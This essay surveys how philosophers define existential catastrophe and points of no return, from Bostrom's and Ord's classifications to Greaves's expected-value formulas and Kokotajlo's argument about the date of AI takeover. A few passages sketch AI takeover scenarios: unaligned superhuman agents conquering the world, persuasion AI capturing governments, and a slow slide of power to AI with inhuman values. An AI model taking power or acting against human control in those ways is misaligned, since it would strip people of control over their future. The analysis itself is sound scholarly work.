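# Points of no return in existential risk: hard thresholds and gradual loss of recoverability

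## What existential risk means and why permanence matters

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out, or that it will survive but permanently lose most of what its future could have held. Writers on the subject discuss examples such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. A point of no return is the state or time after which a given group, with given means, no longer has an acceptable chance of bringing about a good future. Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody is left to attempt a rescue. A civilisation could also pass such a point while its cities stand and its people are healthy, but those cases are much harder to define and recognise.

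### The risk, the catastrophe and the ordinary disaster

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present sense. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the wording to a risk that threatens the "premature extinction" of that life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this destruction.

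The definition includes the word "premature" because humanity cannot last for ever. As the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the heat death of the universe will end the species if nothing else does, and if humanity lasted as long as physics permits, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so descendants who had changed beyond the biological species would still count, and the change might even be welcome. "Potential" is harder to define. Writers disagree over whether it means the best future still open or the future one should expect, and the book chapter *Existential Change* dismisses it as a "fuzzy undefined idea". As a rough starting definition, long-term potential is how good humanity's future could still be.

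An existential catastrophe need not destroy all of humanity's potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a passage in which Ord counts a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe even if some minor kinds of flourishing or "some remote chance of recovery" survive it. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. Convergence Analysis would put "the vast majority" in the definition itself. Under either wording, permanently losing a third of humanity's potential would be terrible but would not qualify. Allowing for a remote chance of recovery also brings probability into the definition, since a state from which humanity might conceivably recover can still count as an existential catastrophe.

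People often confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis gives an example from a model of pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had "a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". They presumably meant the chance of causing an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries some risk of extinction, however small.

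An event can also count as an existential risk even if catastrophe was never possible, because risk in this sense depends on what people could reasonably believe at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as the first existential risk that humans made.

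Existential catastrophes also differ from disasters that strike the whole world and then pass. Bostrom sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Victims can recover from an endurable harm or learn to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal endurable harm, a fatal crash is a personal terminal one, and genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. Bostrom's examples of global but endurable disasters include deep recessions, moderate global warming, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events would be terminal for many of the individuals and peoples caught up in them. The wiki entry *Existential catastrophe*, on the effective altruism discussion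 site EA Forum, applies the same test to the collapse of civilisation, which it classes as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one unless the collapse is irreversible as well as global.

### Extinction, collapse, dystopia and whimper

Ord distinguishes three ways humanity could lose its potential. The first is extinction, for instance from an asteroid several kilometres across. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation does not return. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord gives the example of a disaster that brings down civilisation and ruins the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants remain foragers. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation stays intact but in a terrible form. Ord's example is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime gains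 power over the whole globe, enslaves its people, and leaves them no way out.

Two of the three are described as "unrecoverable". The ten-year empire on Bostrom's list of endurable disasters and Ord's world in chains might look alike to someone living in their fifth year, but they differ in what comes afterwards. Calling a regime or ruin an existential catastrophe is therefore a prediction, often over a very long time, and it needs a reason to support it. Bostrom accepts this requirement for collapse. One might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war, so a plausible story of permanent collapse must explain why they would not.

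The older classification in Bostrom's paper of 2002 cuts the field differently, and it already has a place for slow loss. It has four classes, with names that play on the ways a world might end:

- **Bangs** are sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that extinguish intelligent life. A genetically engineered virus that combined a long latency with high mortality could cause one.
- **Crunches** leave human life going but permanently prevent it from developing to a "posthuman" stage, with capacities far beyond those of people today. Survivors of a collapse might find, for example, that their ancestors had used up the easily mined coal, oil and ores on which a second industrial revolution would depend.
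- **Shrieks** are futures in which humanity reaches the posthuman stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a small group controls the first superintelligent machine and imposes its own peculiar values.
- **Whimpers** begin well. A posthuman civilisation arises and then evolves, "gradually but irrevocably", towards a state in which the things people value have disappeared or survive only in minute quantities.

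The main whimper that Bostrom describes works by selection. Many groups of settlers spread through space and compete for its resources. A group that spends everything on sending out more colonising probes will spread faster than one that keeps something back for art, friendship or pleasure. Over a long period, groups of the first kind fill the universe, and the resources that could have supported valuable lives are used for expansion instead. This can happen without anyone attacking anyone else or deciding that art and friendship are worthless.

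Such a process might take an immense time, but Bostrom argues that it matters now because near-term choices may settle whether civilisation enters a course that leads inevitably to this end. Once the race has begun, it could be difficult or impossible to stop, so the only workable remedy may be to prevent it from starting. This is speculation about the remote future, supported only by general facts about selection. Its value is conceptual, as it describes a loss that may become irrevocable early even though it unfolds slowly.

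### Why permanence matters

The classic argument that permanence matters is a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he supposed that most people think the opposite. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth will remain habitable for perhaps another billion years. The second war would prevent all the human history that could have happened in that time.

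Simple arithmetic shows how much greater a permanent loss is than a temporary one. If, as Bostrom supposes, the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, the future holds 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. A disaster that wiped out the value of an entire century, but from which humanity recovered completely, would destroy the equivalent of 10<sup>9</sup> lives. Losing the whole future would be a loss ten million times as great, so even a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss ten times that of losing a century for certain.

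The same figures can be applied to a single disaster, such as a collapse that sets humanity back a century and leaves a 99% chance of full recovery. The lost century accounts for 10<sup>9</sup> lives, while the 1% chance of never recovering accounts for 10<sup>14</sup>, a hundred thousand times more. On this way of counting, almost all the harm comes from the small chance that the collapse is permanent. Anyone who accepts the calculation has reason to care more about recoverability, the chance that the world can still reach a good future after a disaster, than about how violent the disaster is.

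Not everyone will accept this sum, which assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom adopts these premises as a simplification. Someone who counts only harm to people now alive will find Parfit's first war nearly as bad as the second, and the factor of ten million disappears. Bostrom also points to grounds for concern that do not depend on the arithmetic. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, including the search for knowledge and the hope for a more just society. An existential catastrophe would end or drastically reduce that project. Views of this kind still give permanence special weight, though they do not determine how much. Bostrom also does not hold that existential catastrophes are bad by definition,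 because one might prevent another that was certain to come and would have been worse.

Permanence also changes how people can deal with a risk, whatever their ethics. Societies mostly learn safety from accidents. As Ord explained to Fitch, people work out what failed and find the political will to change it because the damage is plain to see. An experimenter measuring a danger with a 1% chance might want a thousand trials and ten failures. Because an existential catastrophe allows no second trial, estimates of its probability have to rest on indirect evidence and inference, and they could be too high or too low. Ord also concedes that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and do lasting damage of their own.

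### Three dates

The date of a catastrophe can mean the date when the outcome becomes unavoidable, the date when people die or institutions fall, or the date when people realise what has happened or is going to happen.

With climate change, the point of no return, its discovery and the resulting collapse could be centuries apart. Suppose, with invented years, that by 2090 emissions have committed the planet to warming that no later society will be able to stop or survive. Scientists establish this in 2200, and civilisation fails in 2400. Someone who dates the catastrophe to the collapse will place it about three centuries after it could have been prevented. The scientists' warning, though correct, comes 110 years after it could have helped.

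Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the resulting disaster comes later. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, the main worry about climate change is less that humanity will end this century than that present actions may "all but lock in such a disaster for the future", which would still make this century the time of the existential catastrophe. Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years follow the same rule. For harms with delayed effects, they give the chance that the point of no return falls within the century. The review *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* reports that Ord puts this chance at about one in a thousand for climate change, which is not the chance that warming will have destroyed civilisation a hundred years from now.

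The convention follows from the definition. If potential is how good the future could still be, it is lost as soon as no good future can be reached, even if nothing visible has changed. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. The child does not suffer that day, but the harm may already be done. Bostrom's later classification includes a more extreme case, "ephemeral realization", in which humanity attains mature technology and at first uses it well, but the way it attained the technology dooms that excellent state to decay. In that case, the best years in history come after the point of no return. The drawback of the convention is that nobody can observe the date when potential is lost as they would observe a famine, because that date depends on what people could still have done.

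Lock-in is the usual word for what happens on that date. It means that some feature of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, persists indefinitely and resists change. Ord describes every existential catastrophe as locking in a bad set of futures, in which the world has no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation of little or no value.

Lock-in is easy to picture as a single moment, and history has at least one near example. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges on the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain could not tell whether war had begun and ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed. According to Ord, those two men could have launched the weapon on any of the three other submarines in the group, but B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord thinks a launch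 would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war. Whether humanity could have recovered from that war is uncertain, but if it could not, Arkhipov's consent would have made that Saturday the first of the three dates.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord on another kind of danger, a "slow slide" in which people hand an ever larger share of power to AI systems and more and more of the future serves inhuman values. No single officer's consent or refusal decides the outcome. Each transfer of power might be small, and people might be able to reverse any one of them. If the slide ended in a world from which no good future could be reached, would it have become too late on a particular date, or would the chance of turning back only have declined gradually?

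## What is lost: the best possible future or the expected one

Whether humanity has lost its potential depends on if we measure it by the best future still possible or by the expected one. Suppose humanity has declined so far that it has only a one in a thousand chance of recovering, but that recovery would lead to a splendid future. The best possible future is then as good as ever, but the expected future is close to worthless. Ord's definition refers only to the destruction of potential, so it fits either reading. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines potential. Greaves tries to settle the question by testing a series of definitions on difficult cases, several of which involve dictatorships that may or may not last forever.

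### The best future still possible

The simplest candidate definition of potential is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves assumes that a possible future can become impossible, but not the reverse. For example, someone who skips a party may permanently lose the lifelong relationship that would have begun there. Since the set of possible futures can only shrink, the value of the best one can never rise. Any loss of potential in this sense is therefore irreversible by definition.

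This would suit anyone who wants a sharp point of no return, because no one would have to prove separately that a loss is permanent. It also avoids a difficulty that Kritika Maheshwari raises in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book. If potential is the whole set of futures open to humanity, it includes genocides and long ages of mass suffering, and extinction would be bad partly because it rules those out. Maheshwari suggests counting only the good futures. Looking at the best future alone is the most drastic way to do this, but it ignores how likely the terrible ones are.

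Greaves rejects the definition for two reasons. One is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity atom for atom. The chance is extremely small, but the definition depends only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. If such fluctuations count, humanity's potential never changes, whatever happens.

The other reason comes from a case called *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. The best possible future is still the one in which the regime falls and everything afterwards goes well, so potential in this first sense has hardly changed. But Greaves thinks the takeover clearly should count as an existential catastrophe.

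Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had used a similar pair of cases to test Bostrom's definition. In the first, a regime takes over and humanity has no chance of escape. The regime rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. They place the existential catastrophe at the takeover, because after that extinction was only a matter of time. Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent, gives the same result. In the second case there is a slight chance of escape, and the definition gives no clear answer. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since people have the same reasons to prevent it as in the first case. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity later escapes and recovers, because the loss was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential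 "isn't binary".

A defender of the first definition could reply that only realistic possibilities should count, which would exclude the quantum fluctuation. Greaves answers that realistic possibilities can differ from bare ones only in probability, and that once probabilities matter, it is more natural to weight futures by them. Ignoring futures below some probability would also create a sharp boundary that comes from the choice of cut-off and matches no sharp change in the world. With a cut-off of 1%, a fall in the chance of overthrow from 1.1% to 0.9% would count as losing all of humanity's potential, while a fall from 90% to 2% would count as losing none.

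### From actual value to expected value

One might instead call an event an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves regards this as a reasonable definition with some odd consequences. Nobody living soon after a takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might yet fall. Trivial acts could also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road shifts the timing of what several people do next by a minute or so, and such changes eventually affect who is born. If a permanent dictatorship arose a century later as a result, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe.

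Counting only the harm in the event itself, as one counts the deaths in a tsunami, would not help, because most of the harm of any existential catastrophe, including extinction, lies in the long future that follows it. Requiring that the harm be reasonably predictable would bring probabilities back in. Also, "too late" is a claim about the chances that remained at a certain time, but under this definition two regimes with the same 1% chance of falling could differ in status because one of them happened to fall.

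Greaves therefore turns to expected value, the average of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed nearly the same definition. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>C</sub>] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p<sub>X</sub>])

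V is the value of a whole possible history of the world, p is the probability one assigns to each history, and E[V, p] is the resulting average. p<sub>C</sub> is the same set of probabilities adjusted on the supposition that C happens, so the left-hand side is the expected value that C destroys. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the full expected value of humanity's survival, and α is the fraction of it that must be lost.

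Comparing with extinction leaves out value that does not depend on humanity, such as the pleasures of aliens nobody has contacted. It also makes fractions meaningful without assuming which state of the world has zero value, since the formula contains only differences in value.

Suppose a good future is worth 100 and the only alternatives, extinction and permanent dictatorship, are worth 0. Before the takeover, humanity has a 50% chance of the good future, so the expected value is 50. After it, there is a 1% chance of overthrow, which would restore the 50% chance. The chance of the good future is now 0.5%, so the expected value is 0.5. The takeover has reduced the expected value by 99%, although the best possible future is still worth 100.

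A dystopia can also be worse than extinction. If a permanent dictatorship is worth −20, the expected value after the takeover is about −19, and the loss is roughly 139% of the loss extinction would have caused.

The benchmark fails, however, for anyone who thinks that extinction would be no great loss. Suppose the expected future is worth 10 less than extinction, perhaps because of the suffering it contains. With α at 90%, the right-hand side of the formula is −9, so an event that changes nothing meets the definition, because a loss of 0 is greater than −9. Greaves accepts that the definition picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. People who reject that premise would need a different definition if they still want to call a permanent world dictatorship an existential catastrophe.

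### How large a fraction

Greaves suggests setting α at 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable. The choice doesn't matter for the narrow escape hatch, but it does for regimes that are easier to overthrow. The figures below keep the example's values and change only the chance of overthrow.

| Chance of overthrow | Best possible future | Expected value after takeover | Fraction lost | Catastrophe if α is 90%? | Catastrophe if α is 50%? |
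|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 99% | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | 100 | 15 | 70% | No | Yes |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 40% | No | No |

The value of the best possible future stays at 100 until the last chance of overthrow disappears, then falls to 0. Expected value falls smoothly as the chance of overthrow declines, and a boundary appears only because someone has chosen a value for α. Greaves does not mind this, since the ordinary idea of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. But it means the date of a point of no return can depend on a convention, so two people could agree on every fact about a regime with a 30% chance of falling and still disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

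How much the convention matters depends on the range of likely futures. Bostrom thinks the concept of existential risk is most useful if those futures are mostly either very good or very bad, because few cases then lie near the line. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and argues against it. For instance, different groups might divide up the resources of space, with some using them well and others badly. The future could then have almost any fraction of its possible value.

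In the essay's main example, small terrorist groups could make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench enough authoritarian control to make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If survival without such a government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. The 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe under any value of α in the table. Someone who looked only for existential catastrophes would therefore choose the government, even though refusing it has the higher expected value.

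The example seems to me to count against using α to judge which losses matter, rather than against using it to define a term. A threshold can sensibly mark off the worst losses, but it gives no reason to treat a permanent loss just below it as negligible.

### A catastrophe that nobody notices

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people with different information assign different ones. Greaves illustrates this difficulty with a case called *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else may go on hoping for the rest of human history, and their hope is rational given what they know.

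Most people would say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the resistance later discovered the truth, it would only be learning that recovery had been out of reach all along. A definition should distinguish between losing the chance to recover and discovering that it was lost, but the obvious way of using probabilities does not.

Suppose an event destroys expected value if it makes evidential probabilities, those that a person's evidence supports, change for the worse over time. Extinction would then not qualify, because it leaves nobody whose evidence could change. The secret takeover might not qualify either, since hardly anyone receives evidence that it is permanent. The discovery would qualify, although the damage had already happened. If the probabilities were instead people's actual degrees of belief, even a bad day could count as an existential catastrophe if it made someone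 gloomy about the future.

The formula avoids part of this trouble because it depends on what follows if an event happens, whether or not anybody notices. But there are two ways to suppose that the event happens. One is conditioning, the ordinary method of updating on evidence. The other, which Greaves prefers, is counterfactual imaging, which means considering what would be the case if the event were to happen.

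Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose people know that the dictatorship has taken over and think it 10% likely to be permanent. If a permanent regime is worth 0 and a temporary one leaves an expected value of 40, the expected value on their evidence is 36. They then discover strong evidence that the regime is permanent. Conditioning on this discovery might raise the probability of permanence to 99% and lower the expected value to 0.4, so by that method the discovery is an existential catastrophe.

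Imaging takes each possible world in which no discovery happens and moves its probability to the worlds that would have come about if the discovery had happened. Finding a document cannot make a temporary regime permanent, so the probability of a world with a temporary regime moves to worlds in which the regime is still temporary and the document is misleading. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10% and the expected value at 36, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

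The same distinction appears in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing a thousand. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so conditioning recommends taking one box and imaging recommends taking both. Greaves argues, somewhat tentatively, that the definition of catastrophe should also follow causes. Calling the discovery a catastrophe would probably not lead anyone to waste resources trying to prevent it, because people cannot make bad news about the regime less likely without also giving up the chance of good news.

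Even with imaging, whether an event qualifies depends on how one describes it. Judged from the evidence available before the takeover, a takeover described only as "a dictatorship takes over" has a 10% chance of being permanent and reduces the expected value from 50 to 36. That 28% loss is too small to qualify under either value of α. If the same event is described as "a dictatorship takes over for good", the expected value falls to 0 and the event qualifies. In *Secret lock-in*, only the inner circle knows enough to give the second description.

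The formula also faces what Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known it since. By 2023 their probabilities already include the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change their expectations, and the formula shows no loss. A natural answer is to use the evidence people had just before the event. Relative to that evidence, the takeover was an existential catastrophe, even if it no longer changes anyone's expectations.

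### Objective chances

The rival definition replaces evidence with objective chances, which are what they are whether or not anyone knows them. An existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time t<sub>1</sub> and a later time t<sub>2</sub> if

E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t2</sub>] > α × (E[V, p<sub>t1</sub>] − E[V, p<sub>t1</sub><sup>X</sup>])

Here p<sub>t1</sub> and p<sub>t2</sub> are the chances at the two times, and the last term again stands for immediate extinction, judged from the earlier time. The definition compares the chances before and after, so it requires no assumptions about a particular event. In *Secret lock-in* the chance of recovery collapses at the takeover and does not fall again when the resistance finds out. The definition also works for old catastrophes, since the chances in 2010 are the same no matter when we assess them.

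Greaves appeals to the chances that figure in descriptions of the world on a larger scale than fundamental physics. The chances of fundamental physics cannot be the relevant ones, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future has always had a chance of 1, and no event ever changes the expected value of anything. In the larger-scale sense, a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads even if the positions of its atoms settle the result. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even" makes sense in the same way.

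It is hard to say which larger-scale description counts. Chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences describe the world at different levels. A theory of politics based only on how long past dictatorships lasted might give the regime in *Secret lock-in* a fair chance of falling, while one that included its technology would give it almost none. Greaves thinks the true description would include the technology, but doubts that any one level is privileged. On balance, Greaves prefers evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind.

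Objective chances are better suited to dating a point of no return. People want to be able to say that it was already too late in a certain year, although nobody knew it, and a definition tied to their evidence makes this hard to express. Evidential probabilities are better suited to decisions, since people can act only on the evidence they have. The resistance in *Secret lock-in* is right to keep trying, even though its efforts have no real chance of success.

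### What humanity could still achieve

A low expected value does not always mean that it is too late. Suppose a firm treaty would stop a slow-moving disaster and give the future an expected value of 80. Governments have only a 5% chance of agreeing on it, and without it the future is worth nothing, so the expected value is now 4. If it was 50 a few years earlier, it has fallen by 92%, which is enough for an existential catastrophe even with α at 90%. Yet governments could still agree on the treaty, and a campaigner who announced that the point of no return had passed would give people a bad reason to stop working for it.

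Ord considers a reading of potential that captures this, in which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. In the example, this is 80. If ten years of delay weaken the treaty so much that even full agreement would yield an expected value of only 2, potential in this sense falls from 80 to 2, and the opportunity is gone. If the odds of agreement stay the same, expected value falls from 4 to 0.1 over those ten years, and someone looking only at expected value would see another small drop after a much larger one.

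Greaves finds this reading unhelpful. Many existential catastrophes are worrying precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. Under a permanent dictatorship, for example, humanity's best course would be for the dictators to resign and hold elections. If one assumes that humanity will follow its best course, the dictatorship is no longer a problem.

The objection is sound if "humanity" includes the dictators. Maheshwari's review gives a more general reason for caution: humanity is scattered and disorganised and has no procedure for making decisions as a group. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for humanity to have a policy at all. But the objection is much weaker for a particular group. It is almost too late for the resistance, whose best plan may offer a 1% chance of overthrow, worth 0.5 in the earlier example. The dictators could still restore the full 50 tomorrow.

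Expected value measures how bad things have become, given the mistakes people are likely to make, while the best-policy reading, once an agent is specified, measures how much that agent could still put right. A point of no return concerns what can still be put right, so its definition has to mention a group and the means it has.

### Permanence and unlikely recovery

None of the expected-value formulas requires a loss to be permanent. Greaves shows this with a deliberately unrealistic case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people who all live in unrelieved torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal.

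If the suffering is worth −50 and the rest of the future still has an expected value of 50, the total is 0, the same as for immediate extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe under the formula. Yet it was never too late to reach a good future, and someone born in 2200 can expect one as good as if the sadist had never lived.

One could call this loss permanent too, because it will always be true that history as a whole went much worse than it might have. Greaves proposes a more useful sense, in which a loss is permanent only if, for every later time, a large fraction of the expected value from that time onwards has gone. What happens to the sadist's victims does not make the years after 2200 any worse, so the case fails this test. Greaves adds permanence to the preferred definition as a separate condition. This narrows the definition but keeps attention on the cases that people fear.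 In Greaves's final version, an event qualifies if it *permanently* destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future, judged by evidential probabilities and counterfactual imaging, with immediate extinction as the baseline.

The remaining puzzle is the regime that is almost certain to last and then falls. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call its overthrow an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. In the running example, the takeover reduces expected value from 50 to 0.5 and the overthrow restores it to 50. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, expected value falls from 0.5 to 0. They count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys the expected value that remained, although the loss is only about a hundredth of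 the first.

They call the chance of a eucatastrophe "existential hope", by analogy with existential risk. The origin of life may have been one such event, and Greaves mentions the successful settlement of space as a possible future one. Raising hope and reducing risk are often the same activity. If a good future worth 100 has an even chance, securing it would add 50 to the expected value and losing it would take away 50, so anything that improves the odds both raises hope and reduces risk. But if the good future is already 99% likely, there is much more risk to reduce than hope to raise, because losing it would take away 99 and securing it would add only 1.

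Describing the story as a catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe has an advantage over saying, with hindsight, that the takeover was never a catastrophe. It recognizes both that people had every reason to prevent the takeover, given what they knew, and that things turned out far better than they could have expected. The word "permanent" fits awkwardly, since humanity recovered from a loss that was supposed to last. It fits better if permanence is a forecast made at the time of the takeover, when the expected value of every later period had fallen by 99%. Such a forecast should fail about once in a hundred cases. One escape would therefore be weak evidence that observers had announced the point of no return too early, but if thirty such regimes in a hundred fell, their estimate of the chance of recovery would have been badly wrong.

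## When it becomes too late, for whom and by what means

Under a lasting dictatorship, it can be too late for the resistance to change course while the dictators still could. The date of a point of no return therefore depends on who would have to act, what they can do, how fast they can do it, and how small a chance of success they will accept. Writers on AI risk have argued about whether any single date is worth naming given these dependencies, and climate scientists have calculated how far the date moves when the assumptions change.

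### Before the takeover

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that plans should focus on the date when the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That date comes before the visible event people usually imagine as an AI takeover, after which AI systems hold political power, give people orders and control the use of force. It could also fall years before milestones that forecasters often use, such as the release of a superhuman AI system or a doubling of the world economy within four years.

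In one of Kokotajlo's three scenarios, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it isolated, but nobody knows how to align such a system, that is, how to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. Rival developers will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. They will release unaligned systems that only another unaligned system could oppose. These systems might take years to conquer the world, but Kokotajlo regards the outcome as settled.

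In another scenario, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for making them safe, and they are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI development or keep AI out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk then wish they had done more research earlier, or had built a political movement while the opposition was weaker.

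In the remaining scenario, the AI systems are even less capable. They are good only at persuasion, but powerful factions have used them so heavily that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the danger seriously. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the community working on the risk falls apart, or becomes worse at seeking the truth and finding good plans.

These sketches include no estimate of how likely they are, and each rests on a judgement about what certain people cannot do. If the rival developers will release their systems in one year, a campaigner who needs two years to persuade them is too late, but a government that could close their data centres within a week might not be.

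Kokotajlo presents the argument as basically Ord's, since Ord also looks to the time when people can still act. But Ord's date marks the loss of humanity's potential, while Kokotajlo's marks one group's loss of influence, and one can happen without the other. Suppose safety researchers lose all access to AI companies, but the companies have a 90% chance of building safe systems anyway. The researchers have passed their point of no return, yet humanity still has most of its expected future.

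The post's practical lesson concerns careers. Suppose someone expects AI systems to control the world in fifteen years, and expects the last good chance of preventing this to pass in six. A doctorate and a first research post that produce useful work only after eight years would come two years too late, even though the takeover would still be seven years away. One reader concluded that most plans to spend several years earning credentials looked unattractive, but that goes too far if the dates are uncertain. If there is a 30% chance that the opportunity closes within eight years, the doctorate still has a 70% chance of being useful in time, and it could be better than a quicker plan that was sure to achieve half as much. Kokotajlo later added that such decisions should also account for other possible points of no return, such as those from nuclear war and pandemics.

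### The ball and the net

In the discussion of the post, Zack M. Davis objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a feature of the world, when it belongs to somebody's plan for changing the world. Davis argued that the idea makes sense only relative to a class of interventions. In Davis's example, somebody wants to keep a falling ball from hitting the ground, and when it becomes too late depends on what they have to stop it with.

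Suppose the ball weighs 1 kg and only a net can stop it, but the net breaks above a certain momentum (mass times speed). Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so its momentum grows by 9.8 kg·m/s each second. A net that can hold 20 kg·m/s can catch the ball during about the first 2 seconds of its fall (20 ÷ 9.8), and a net that can hold 40 kg·m/s can catch it during about the first 4.

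If the ball falls from 100 metres, and air resistance is negligible, it lands after about 4.5 seconds with a momentum of 44. The weaker net becomes useless when the ball is still almost 80 metres above the ground, and the stronger one when it is about 18 metres above the ground. A net that holds 50 would catch the ball at any height, so its owner faces no point of no return before the impact. Response time also matters, because if a net takes 1.5 seconds to spread, the owner of the weaker one has to decide within about half a second of the ball's release.

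Davis thought it would be odd to use the date when people lose the ability to save the ball to decide how strong a net to buy, because that date depends on the net. People can easily make the same mistake with larger dangers. Someone who reads that the world has ten years left may ask what can be done in that time, but a better question is which investments would extend it to twenty.

Kokotajlo accepted the substance of the objection but denied having made the mistake. He replied that he had written from the start about what "we" could do, meaning a person or group with some present influence, and that most readers would have understood that the date was relative to them. Another participant made a similar defense, pointing out that the opening of the post already defined the date by an ability to reduce risk.

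In the example, the date depends on somebody's plan but is not a matter of opinion. The planner chooses only which net to consider. Once the ball and the net are specified, the moment at which the net would fail is as much a physical fact as the moment of impact, and an observer can be wrong about it.

That choice is much harder outside physics. One participant observed that if "could" is read loosely enough, there is hardly ever a point of no return from AI, because someone could always type the complete code of a safe superintelligence. This is physically possible, but nobody knows what to type. A useful list of means must therefore leave out actions that the group could not find or could not recognise as the right ones.

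A group's means can therefore grow as it learns. One commenter described a future in which people can steer a little less each day until only a miracle would help, and then the opposite, in which people start out blind and gradually learn enough to be of real use. Both can happen at once. Suppose engineers strengthen the weaker net by 5 kg·m/s every second while the ball falls. The ball's momentum then overtakes the net's strength after 20 ÷ (9.8 − 5), or about 4.2 seconds, instead of 2. If they could strengthen it by at least 9.8 kg·m/s every second, it would never be too late. Whether a danger has a point of no return can thus depend on whether it grows faster than the means of dealing with it.

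### How much influence had already gone

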